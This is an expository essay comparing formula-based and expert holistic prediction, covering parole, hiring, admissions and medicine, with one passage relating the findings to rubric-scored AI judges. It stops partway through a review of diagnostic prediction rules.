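# Scoring rules versus expert judgment: what research on assessing people shows, and what it predicts for AI oversight

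## How evidence about a person becomes a verdict

Mechanical combination and holistic judgment are two ways of turning evidence about a person or a piece of work into a verdict. In mechanical combination, a fixed rule combines several pieces of evidence into one answer, which is the same whoever applies the rule. In holistic judgment, an expert weighs the same evidence in their head, with no fixed rule. Older literature calls holistic judgment "clinical judgment" because much of the early argument was among psychologists who worked with patients. Parole boards, employers, admissions offices and essay markers also face the choice between the two methods.

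Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s. Most of the comparisons check the verdict against an outcome, meaning a later fact such as whether a released prisoner kept the terms of parole, how a new employee performed, or what grades a student got. An essay mark often has no such outcome, so it is much harder to say whose mark was right.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

The word "mechanical" tends to mislead. It suggests a multiple-choice test in place of a conversation, but that would be a change in how one collects evidence, and the dispute is about how one combines it afterwards. An interviewer's impression of an applicant can go into a formula perfectly well, as Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, point out, so long as the interviewer writes it down as a number. Equally,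 an admissions officer can have nothing but test scores on the desk and still decide by feel. Each step can go either way, which gives four designs:

| | Combining by rule | Combining by judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting by rule** | A clerk puts a test score and school grades into an equation | An admissions officer looks at the same two numbers and decides |
| **Collecting by judgment** | Interviewers rate an applicant on several traits and add up the ratings | A manager talks with the applicant and decides |

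The Apgar score for newborn babies belongs in the bottom left cell. A trained observer checks the baby's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and scores each 0, 1 or 2. Adding up the five scores takes no training.

The same people can be good at collecting evidence about a person and bad at combining it into a prediction. Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set off the modern debate, gives an example in a passage excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Skilled readers of case files rated particular features of a client's first interview, and a crude formula that combined their ratings predicted fairly well which clients would later make progress. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one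 another. The check used only 47 new cases, so it is weak evidence, but it compares two ways of combining evidence while keeping the way it was collected the same.

### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison Meehl found concerns parole, the release of prisoners under supervision before their sentences end. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled, 1,000 from each of three institutions. Burgess took 21 factors from their files, including type of offense, previous criminal record, work record, age, and conduct in prison. He divided each factor into classes and counted how many men in each class had violated parole.

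Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, uses the work records of the 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet to show how Burgess turned a factor into a point. Overall, 28.4 percent of the men violated parole. The rate was 44.4 percent among men with no previous work record, 30.3 among casual workers, 24.3 among irregular workers and 12.2 among regular workers. Men in a class with a rate below the overall one got a point, so regular and irregular workers each got one and the others got none. Burgess did this for all 21 factors and added the points with equal weight, giving each man a score from 0 to 21.

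Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting table for Joliet. The last column here converts its percentages back into men.

| Points | Men | Percent who violated parole | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1 | 16 |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7 | 25 |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1 | 30 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9 | 126 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1 | 57 |
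| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0 | 19 |

Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess counted parole violations, though retellings often say the men "committed another crime", which is not quite the same. His table separates minor violations from major ones, and the single violation in the top group was minor. The table is based on official records, so a man who violated parole without being caught counts as a success.

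Two prison psychiatrists had sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. Their predictions of success were right 85 percent of the time for one psychiatrist and 80 percent for the other. Their predictions of failure were much less accurate, right 30 percent of the time for one and 51 percent for the other.

How the score compares with the psychiatrists depends on the cutoff between predicted success and predicted failure, and two well-known accounts use different cutoffs. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, counts ten points or more as a prediction of success. The score is then correct for 86 percent of the predicted successes and 51 percent of the predicted failures, so it matches or beats both psychiatrists on both counts. Meehl's book gives 76 and 69 percent, which the same table yields with a cutoff of seven points.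 At that cutoff, the score is somewhat worse than the psychiatrists at picking successes and far better at picking failures. Both accounts are correct, because moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to both sides. The psychiatrists could classify hard cases as doubtful, and Burgess did not report how many they put in that category. He also tested the score on the same men whose records he had used to build it.

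Someone who predicted success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have been wrong 285 times. Someone using the score would have been wrong 243 times with a cutoff of seven points and 278 times with a cutoff of ten. The gain from 21 factors is modest because the two groups usually quoted hold only 93 men, while 287 men scored seven to nine points, where the chance of violation was not far from even. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan checked 22 published parole tables in 1949 and found that the tables cut errors by an average of 16 percent compared with making the same prediction for everyone.

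Men released later also behaved differently from those released earlier. A federal study built a table from 5,683 prisoners released in 1933 and 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the following months, but the rates no longer followed a steady progression. When Michael Hakeem compared a 1938 Illinois table with men paroled in 1939 and 1940, he found that violation rates had fallen at every score, so the table overstated the danger.

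Illinois was already using the method by then. From 1933, its parole board received a statement of the statistical odds for each prisoner. Burgess (1936) explains in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that the board also received a psychiatrist's report, held a hearing with the prisoner, and made the decision itself. He approved of this and warned against using the odds "too mechanically".

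### Where the points and weights come from

Rules that look alike on paper can have very different origins. A regression formula is the most thoroughly statistical kind. Its maker takes past cases with known outcomes and finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to what happened. For a job, Meijer and colleagues write the general form as

suitability = w₁ × ability test + w₂ × conscientiousness + w₃ × life history + w₄ × interview

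where regression supplies the four w's. Often an employer has no past data good enough to estimate them. The simplest substitute is unit weights: put all the scores on the same scale, give each a weight of 1, and add. Alternatively, experts can choose the weights. Meijer and colleagues work through five invented applicants, two of whom show what is at stake. One scores 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4 on the four items, the other 4, 4, 3.5 and 2. With unit weights they get 13 and 13.5. If an expert decides that the ability test and the interview should count double, they get 20.5 and 19.5, and the order flips. The best of the five applicants comes out on top either way.

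Giving every item equal weight often loses little accuracy, though critics called Burgess's use of equal weights crude almost at once. Vold scored Minnesota parolees with and without weights, and the two sets of scores correlated closely, at 0.92. But adding up items only works if each one is scored in the right direction, and adding weak items to a strong one can make the prediction worse.

A rule can also be a model of a judge. Its maker finds the weights that best reproduce an expert's past decisions, then applies those weights to new cases in the expert's place. Lewis Goldberg's *Man vs Model of Man* (1970) is the classic source. The model can be built from a record of the expert's decisions, without data on outcomes. It keeps the expert's general policy and removes the day-to-day inconsistency in applying it.

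Most people have met expert-written rubrics at school. These are lists of criteria, often with levels or weights, that experts draw up from what they know. A rubric need not involve statistics. Recht gives the example of a tax credit, where fixed income thresholds determine who qualifies and nobody has estimated anything from past cases. A more ambitious example is Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the illness to whether the patient had an "oral-erotic" character, and Wittman set the weights by judgment after reading earlier studies.

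Burgess chose the 21 factors in his score and kept all of them, but violation rates decided which classes earned a point. The score resembles a rubric because it lists items worth one point each, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the points as going to whatever expert opinion considered favorable. Vold's account, written three years after the study, contradicts that description. For example, the 1928 score gave irregular workers a point because they had violated a little less often than average at Joliet. Common sense would mark them down, and Burgess himself listed them among the poor risks when he spoke to a prison conference in 1936.

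Burgess used a fitted rule, one whose items or weights come from data on known outcomes, rather than an expert-written rule. Much of the best-known evidence for mechanical combination concerns fitted rules, and it does not necessarily apply to lists that experts write unaided.

### Validity, AUC and reliability

Validity is how well a score predicts the outcome. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose four applicants score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test, and a year later their supervisors rate their work 2, 1, 4 and 3. The test separated the stronger pair from the weaker pair but got the order wrong within each, and the correlation is 0.6. Real correlations are often lower. In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of Minnesota freshmen, predictions from an equation with two inputs had a correlation of 0.45 with men's first-term grades,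 and college counselors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35. For women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69.

A validity figure means more when it comes from new cases, because some of the patterns a rule picks up from old data are due to chance. The formula built from the case readers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with progress among the clients used to develop it, and at 0.52 among new clients.

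For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three men who kept parole scored 9, 12 and 14 points, and two who violated it scored 6 and 11. The man who kept parole has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all but the pair of 9 and 11, so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83. For Burgess's Joliet table it is about 0.79, counting men in the same band as ties. The AUC uses the whole ranking, so it does not depend on whether the cutoff is seven points or ten. But it does not measure whether the predicted rates are right. A table can overstate everyone's risk, as the 1938 Illinois table did, and still rank people well.

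Reliability is how closely repeated scorings of the same work agree, whether by one rater or several. If two markers each pass or fail ten essays and give the same verdict on eight, they agree 80 percent of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance, since two markers who each passed half the essays at random would agree on about five. Agreement also doesn't prove validity, because two markers who both grade by handwriting may agree almost perfectly.

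Combining evidence mechanically makes the adding perfectly reliable, but it doesn't make the evidence itself any more reliable. One of Burgess's factors was "social type", with classes such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster and farm boy. Vold objected that one man could be several of these at once and doubted that anyone else would sort 1,000 cases as Burgess had. Burgess never checked, but in his own study Vold classified some cases a second time to see how often his entries matched.

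### The positions in the dispute

Developers of AI systems now face the same choice. A language model produces far more answers than experts could read, so developers ask experts to write down once, in a rubric, what a good answer contains. A second model, the AI judge, collects the evidence by something like judgment, deciding whether an answer meets each criterion, and a rule then combines the results into one score. Experts usually choose the rubric's criteria and weights without data on later outcomes.

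Researchers who study how people are assessed take three positions on how to reach a verdict. Advocates of formulas hold that a fixed rule should combine the evidence, because it treats every case alike and, in nearly all of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl review, predicted about as well as experts or better. Defenders of the expert's whole judgment hold that the meaning of each part of a case depends on the other parts, so no list written in advance can replace someone who understands the case. Supporters of structured judgment want experts to work through a fixed list of factors, so that they overlook nothing important, and then make the final decision themselves.

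## The case for combining evidence by formula

Advocates of formulas begin with the cases in which formulas and experts disagree. Grove and Meehl give the example of a dental school applicant called Jones. An equation predicts that Jones will do well, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school has to admit or reject Jones, so it has to follow one method and ignore the other. Grove and Meehl use this example to answer people who call the dispute needless because a sensible school uses both methods. In most settings the methods disagree about a sizable share of cases.

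The psychologists most closely identified with this position are Meehl, Robyn Dawes, David Faust, William Grove and Nathan Kuncel. They hold that the school should find out which method has been right more often and use it. They are happy to let experts collect the evidence.

Meehl's 1954 book applied the same test to an expert's feeling that a particular case is different. A psychologist may accept that a table is usually right and still feel sure that it is wrong about this patient. Meehl replied that the feeling has a success rate too. Suppose a formula and a psychologist each make a yes-or-no prediction for 200 patients and disagree on 50 of them. In each of those 50 cases exactly one of them is right. If the psychologist is right in 30, the hospital should listen to the objections. If the psychologist is right in only 20, following the objections would cost the hospital ten correct predictions.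 The psychologist's confidence doesn't tell anyone which of these is true. (Meehl did allow for rare facts, such as a broken leg, that plainly change the forecast.)

A more philosophical objection is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor or a parole board has to deal with one person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. The patient would not be satisfied to hear that percentages are irrelevant because every patient is unique. They also imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one live round in its six chambers or a revolver with five. The prisoner will never repeat the game, but would be foolish to ignore the odds. Grove and Meehl concede that one person belongs to many groups. The suicide rate among patients of Jones's age may differ from the rate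 among patients with Jones's diagnosis, and someone has to choose which rate to use.

Some clinicians accept the research but think it applies only to other clinicians. Grove and Meehl reply that if 20 studies test five clinicians each, and one or two of the 100 beat the formula, a clinician who has never checked their own accuracy against it has little reason to think they are one of those few. In a study by Melton, which Meehl describes in a passage excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, 14 counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two inputs, and the other three were more accurate, but not by a statistically significant margin. Meehl pointed out that it would take repeated testing over time to tell whether those three were better judges or just luckier.

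### Meehl's first count

In 1954, Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the expert or better. The exception involved a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie.

Several of the results were close. In 1936 Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, compared four sets of predictions of the grades of 100 Harvard freshmen. One set came from an equation that used high school rank and College Board scores. The other three came from members of the freshman dean's office, who had those two figures as well as letters of recommendation, a list of activities and the student's own statement. All four sets had correlations with grades in the 0.60s, and the equation came second. In Sarbin's Minnesota study, the equation was ahead by 0.10 for men and 0.01 for women.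 Meehl reported in his book that the methods did not differ significantly in that study. Grove and Meehl later called the difference for men significant, but with only 73 men a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Meehl acknowledged that he knew little about how skilled many of the experts were, and that only five of the studies reported results for each expert separately. Some researchers had also tested their formulas on the same cases they had used to find the weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. But eight of the studies with several predictors used weights chosen by judgment or another rough method, so those formulas could probably have been more accurate. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought Sarbin's earlier sweeping conclusion in favor of statistics was premature.

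By 1986 he no longer did. He counted about 90 studies, of which hardly half a dozen even slightly favored the expert, and wrote that "it is time to draw a practical conclusion".

### What makes a comparison fair

Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the case to a wide scientific readership in *Science* in 1989. They returned to it in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) with a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer saw each prisoner, read the earlier staff reports and made a recommendation. Of 743 cases that the board decided after interviews in 1977 and 1978, it followed the recommendation in all but one and granted parole in 84.7 percent.

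The interviewers had also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of further crime, risk of dangerous crime, and potential for assault. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had committed a crime, absconded or broken the terms of parole. No rating correlated above 0.06 with any of these outcomes. A formula with three items (type of offense, number of convictions, and rule violations in the last year of prison) had a correlation of 0.22.

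That correlation is low, and the case for the formula here is mostly that the interviewers' ratings were close to worthless. The test put the interviewers at a slight disadvantage, because the follow-up could include only people the board had released, largely on their advice. They did better at predicting how serious a new crime would be. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, their ratings of potential for assault had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but whether the parolee had used heroin had a correlation of 0.45.

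Studies in other fields found similar results. Libby asked bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a statistical method. Einhorn studied pathologists who rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then almost always fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. Einhorn's result is especially useful because all of the formula's information came from the pathologists.

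Dawes and colleagues set out two rules for such comparisons, both from Meehl's book. Researchers must test a formula on cases that weren't used to build it, and they must give the formula and the expert the same evidence. Researchers have often broken the second rule, nearly always by giving the expert more. If the formula still does better, the conclusion holds despite the expert's advantage, but if the expert does better, nobody can tell whether the expert combined the evidence better or had better evidence.

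In intensive care, a scoring system called APACHE-II predicted less accurately than a specialist who had examined the patient and taken a history. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the specialist may have noticed signs at the bedside that the system left out, and that the system's makers could add them. They report that a later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

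A hospital that had only APACHE-II, though, was right to trust its specialist. A manager has to choose between the expert and the formula that exist today, so the most useful comparison for a researcher studying how to combine evidence is not always the one a manager needs. Recht goes further and argues that the way these comparisons are set up favors the formula.

Dawes applied the argument at his own university, the University of Oregon. He found that a single figure, such as undergraduate grades, predicted success in the graduate psychology program better than the admissions committee did with the whole file. He also found that a cutoff would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without losing anyone it had accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, then slipped in some from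 below it who seemed to have particular strengths. No one noticed, and no one rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The cutoff could therefore replace the committee's judgment of applicants below it, but since none of those applicants enrolled, we don't know how they would have done.

### The 136 studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior. Topics included diagnosis, treatment outcomes, job success and parole violations. The people making predictions ranged from novices to medical subspecialists, and the formulas from a cutoff on one score to early artificial intelligence.

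Grove and Meehl described the project's rules in a 1996 summary. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people. They could use the same information, or one could use only part of what the other had, and in every such case the formula had less. The team also left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done with their doubtful men. Many studies included several of the 617 comparisons, so the team used the median difference as each study's result.

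They then had to decide how large a difference should count. They converted every result to a scale on which zero means equal accuracy, and treated anything beyond 0.1 in either direction as a clear win. For hit rates, the conversion takes the arcsine of the square root of the proportion correct:

difference = arcsin √(formula's hit rate) − arcsin √(expert's hit rate)

If an expert is right 50 percent of the time and a formula 60 percent, the difference is 0.886 − 0.785, or just over 0.1. A formula that is right 75 percent of the time wins only if the expert is right no more than about 66 percent of the time. Around these levels, a win requires a gap of nine or ten percentage points. Some later summaries give the gap as five points, which makes the test sound easier than it was. When accuracy is measured by correlation, a formula at 0.57 narrowly beats an expert at 0.50.

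The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the expert in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. (The 1996 summary gives 64, 8 and 64.) On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. In other versions of the analysis, the formula was clearly better in as few as 33 percent of studies and the expert in as many as 16 percent.

A study that counts as a tie can include a group for which the formula was clearly more accurate. On the same scale, Sarbin's equation outperformed the counselors by 0.12 for men and 0.02 for women. The median of these differences is 0.07, which would make the study a tie.

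Nearly half the studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. But formulas won 63 of the 71 studies that had a winner, far too many to be chance if the two methods were equally good. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts do better, but they found nothing in common among the eight studies that experts won. They attributed these results to chance combined with the extra information that experts often had. That is plausible, though eight scattered studies are also too few to reveal much of a pattern.

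Experts' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they fared against formulas, and extra information did not put them ahead. Grove and colleagues report that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. According to the 1996 summary, weighted formulas such as regression equations gave the best results. Plain sums of raw scores did not seem to work as well, which is a reason for caution about rubrics that simply add up points.

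In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research, looking only at mental health practitioners. They found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most strictly selected studies. The advantage varied with what the practitioners were predicting, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. The two reviews cover overlapping fields and decades, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

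The evidence is less clear for medical diagnosis. Many hospitals use prediction rules that estimate a patient's chance of having a disease from past cases with known outcomes. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between such rules and doctors mainly to their different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. A method with a lower threshold will miss fewer sick patients but wrongly diagnose more healthy ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm each error does, and neither has to be more accurate overall. Burgess's parole score raised the same difficulty.

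When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, advocates of formulas usually prefer the formula because it tends to cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as a clerk applying a formula under supervision. But formulas don't always cost less. Grove and Meehl mention a computerized interpretation of a personality test that cost about $30 per case in the 1990s. A clinician earning $30 an hour could usually interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20, so the clinician was the better choice if the two were equally accurate.

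### Hiring and university admissions

The size of the gap at work and in education was unknown until Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In the studies of work, the experts knew the jobs and organizations. The researchers matched the evidence available to experts and formulas as closely as they could, and never let the formula use information the experts lacked. They cut two very large samples down to a typical size so they would not dominate the results.

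An equation fitted to one group of people does worse on the next, a problem Meehl had raised in 1954. The loss is greatest when there are many predictors and few people. Often no one had tested the equation on new people, so Kuncel and colleagues estimated the loss in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well an equation would do with ideal weights, which an employer could approach by refining its weights over the years. The stricter one estimates how well the existing equation would do on the next group of applicants.

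| Outcome | Samples | Expert judgment | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| College or graduate grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The figures are average validities. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference between 0.28 and 0.44 as an improvement of more than 50 percent. Under the stricter correction, the improvement is 43 percent.

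Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well, an employer hires the 30 percent who score highest, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Picking at random would give 50 good hires in every 100. Expert judgment, with a validity of 0.28, would give about 63, and a formula, with a validity of 0.44, about 71. The stricter estimate of 0.40 for the formula would give 69. The formula adds six to eight good hires per hundred. That gain is worthwhile if it costs nothing extra, though many hires would still be mistakes.

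Under the stricter correction, the formula's advantage disappears for advancement and for other academic results, a mixed group that covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and finishing a degree. The two ties have different causes. For advancement, the formula was ahead in all five samples before any correction, but four of the formulas were regression equations, and one of those used half a dozen kinds of evidence about only 35 people, so the correction is large. The tie in other academic results is an average of three studies whose results differ widely. Experts' validity was 0.42 in one, 0.74 in another and 0.19 in Dawes's study of the Oregon committee, which included committee ratings for only 23 students.

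The 0.74 comes from a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings beat a formula with a validity of 0.54. The faculty had one more piece of evidence than the formula. This study's sample is the only one of the 25 in which the experts did better than the formula, even before any correction.

The data are thinner than the headline result suggests. The newest of the nine academic samples dates from 1972. Of the nine samples behind the job performance figure, three came from personal communication, two from one unpublished 1974 doctoral dissertation, and one from Kuncel's own master's thesis. For another, the validities of the formula and the assessors come from separate reviews, and it isn't clear that the assessors saw the same information the formula used. Unpublished results aren't necessarily worse, and including them guards against a bias toward striking findings, but outsiders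 can't easily check them.

In eight of the work samples, the formula gave every score the same weight, so no one had tuned the weights to the people in the sample and no correction was needed. The formula was ahead in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17, so the worry about untested formulas matters less than it might.

Kuncel and colleagues know of no evidence that a changing job leaves a formula out of date while an expert adapts. They say that the main components of managers' jobs have stayed much the same for decades, and that a formula loses little accuracy when the right weights change moderately. If a job did change, they add, an expert could choose new weights for the formula, and it would still predict better than the expert deciding case by case. Their argument is strong when an employer only needs a ranking, for example to fill ten vacancies with the ten highest scorers. A parole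 board also needs to know how dangerous each prisoner is, and the Illinois table of 1938 went out of date for that purpose within two years.

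## The case for the expert's whole judgment

Meehl's critics had an argument older than his book. In 1942 the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport considered a delinquent from a broken home. If 80 percent of such delinquents offend again, a statistician will say this one has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport thought this was a plain error of logic. He argued that the delinquent is either certain to offend again or certain to go straight, and that someone who knew all the causes in his case could say which. Recht quotes the passage, in which Allport concludes that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial".

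Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered doctors who made the same argument. He said that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from earlier patients either, and clinical experience would be as useless as statistics.

Hill's reply answers the claim that groups teach us nothing about individuals, but it doesn't answer a more modest version of Allport's argument, that a caseworker who knows the delinquent well may know facts that the table leaves out. Suppose 100 delinquents come from broken homes and 80 of them will offend again. Predicting that all 100 will offend again is right 80 times. A caseworker who studies each one picks out 15 as exceptions who will not. If 8 of the 15 exceptions are correct, the caseworker is right 81 times in all, and if only 7 are, 79 times. To do better than the blanket prediction, the caseworker therefore has to be right about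 more than half of the exceptions, when picking them at random would be right for about a fifth. That takes knowledge of the individual, and Allport gave no evidence that caseworkers have it.

The psychologist Robert Holt thought that Meehl's studies had never tested such knowledge fairly. In articles from 1958 and 1970, he objected that the studies compared tuned formulas with clinicians working on unfamiliar tasks. Someone building an equation to predict freshman grades can set its weights using the grades of earlier students, but the clinicians often had no such preparation. Holt called their method "naive" clinical judgment. He wanted formulas compared with "sophisticated" clinicians, who would first study what the job or course demands and try out their methods on earlier cases.

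This complaint is fair for some of the early studies, since nothing in a psychologist's training with patients prepares them to forecast grades, but it doesn't fit others. The Pennsylvania parole interviewers were doing their ordinary work. According to Grove and Meehl, Sarbin's counselors interviewed each student and had an eight-page form on the student's background, as well as several tests that the equation didn't use. In the hiring studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, the experts knew the jobs, and half of the formulas used equal weights.

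### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance that he goes close to zero.

Adding broken legs to the table would only help with broken legs. Professor Glotz might also stay at home because of a flood, a death in the family or a visit from the dean. Each is too rare for anyone to have enough past cases to estimate its effect, and the list of such events is endless. A person who understands why people go to the movies can see at once that such an event matters, even if it has never come up before. Meehl, the leading advocate of formulas, granted that the human brain could notice the unusual in a way that the statistical methods of his day could not.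 This is perhaps the best argument for keeping an expert involved.

Meehl thought it justified very little in practice, partly because broken legs are rare. Suppose the table covers 1,000 professors and is right about 900 of them, and five of the others have broken legs. An observer who spots all five raises the number of correct predictions to 905. But suppose the observer also sees something special about 50 other professors (one looks tired, another has been quarreling with a colleague) and predicts that they will stay home too. If 40 of them go to the movies anyway, the observer loses 40 correct predictions and gains ten. The total falls to 875, which is worse than the table alone.

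An observer can check whether a leg is broken and doesn't need a theory of personality to predict the effect. A therapist's sense that a patient has begun to improve is much harder to check, and its link to the outcome is much less certain, but it may feel just as decisive. Meehl therefore wanted to treat these feelings as predictions and count how often they came true. The broken-leg example supports letting an expert override the formula when a fact is plain, decisive and missing from the formula. Only records of actual overrides could show whether experts can tell such facts from impressions that only feel decisive.

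### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had opposite sympathies, tried to work out when experts do have this ability. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually thought of only one plan at a fire, though he had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, and he still felt sure after figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

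In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern the expert has stored in memory. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance for the expert to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

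Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. The early signs of infection are fairly regular, a nurse sees many sick babies, and each baby's condition soon shows whether the nurse was right. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular incidents and drew out a set of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

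Parole interviewers have neither reliable cues nor quick feedback to learn from. Even a purpose-built formula had a correlation of only 0.22 with the Pennsylvania parolees' outcomes, which suggests that the available cues were weak. An interviewer would have to wait months to learn how a released prisoner had behaved, and could never learn how those kept in prison would have behaved if released, so even twenty years in the job may not teach an interviewer much about who will reoffend.

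Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

The conditions for developing skill can differ between tasks in the same job. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. So it makes little sense to ask whether auditors or doctors are experts in general. Their confidence is also a poor guide to their skill, because it depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that, since the 1990s, the consensus has been that experts develop real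 skill only under specifiable conditions.

This account also explains much of the formulas' record. Most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled involved noisy or very complex situations. In such situations, people have trouble learning weak cues from experience, and a formula gains by using those cues the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in that tradition in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. Formulas also have an advantage in work so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, such as running an airport train.

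Using a formula requires knowing which variables matter, measuring the outcome reliably, finding enough similar past cases, and having reason to think that conditions will stay the same. A fire commander outside a burning building has no table of similar buildings to consult and so has to rely on expert judgment.

The evidence for the nurses and commanders is weaker than it looks because researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare them with less experienced people. An experienced nurse can be far better than a new one and still be less accurate than a formula that uses the same cues. Nobody could have tried such a formula before the researchers drew out the cues, since no one had written them down. The researchers then turned the cues into a training program for new nurses, but a statistician could equally have turned them into a score.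 The nurses' skill is excellent evidence that experts notice things existing rules leave out, but it doesn't show that experts should also be the ones to combine what they notice into a judgment.

### Doctors against prediction rules

Medicine comes closer than most fields to the comparison Holt wanted, because doctors can make predictions about their own patients during their normal work. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses the worry about artificial experiments and writes that one would want a representative sample of actual cases. Several reviews have now collected studies of roughly this kind, and doctors do much better in them than psychologists did in Meehl's.

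*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. Every rule was built by statistical analysis and had to be tested on patients from a different time or place than those used to build it. In 41 comparisons, the doctor worked without seeing the rule's result. The review measures how many patients each method would clear of the disease, which saves them further tests, and how many of the cleared patients actually have it.

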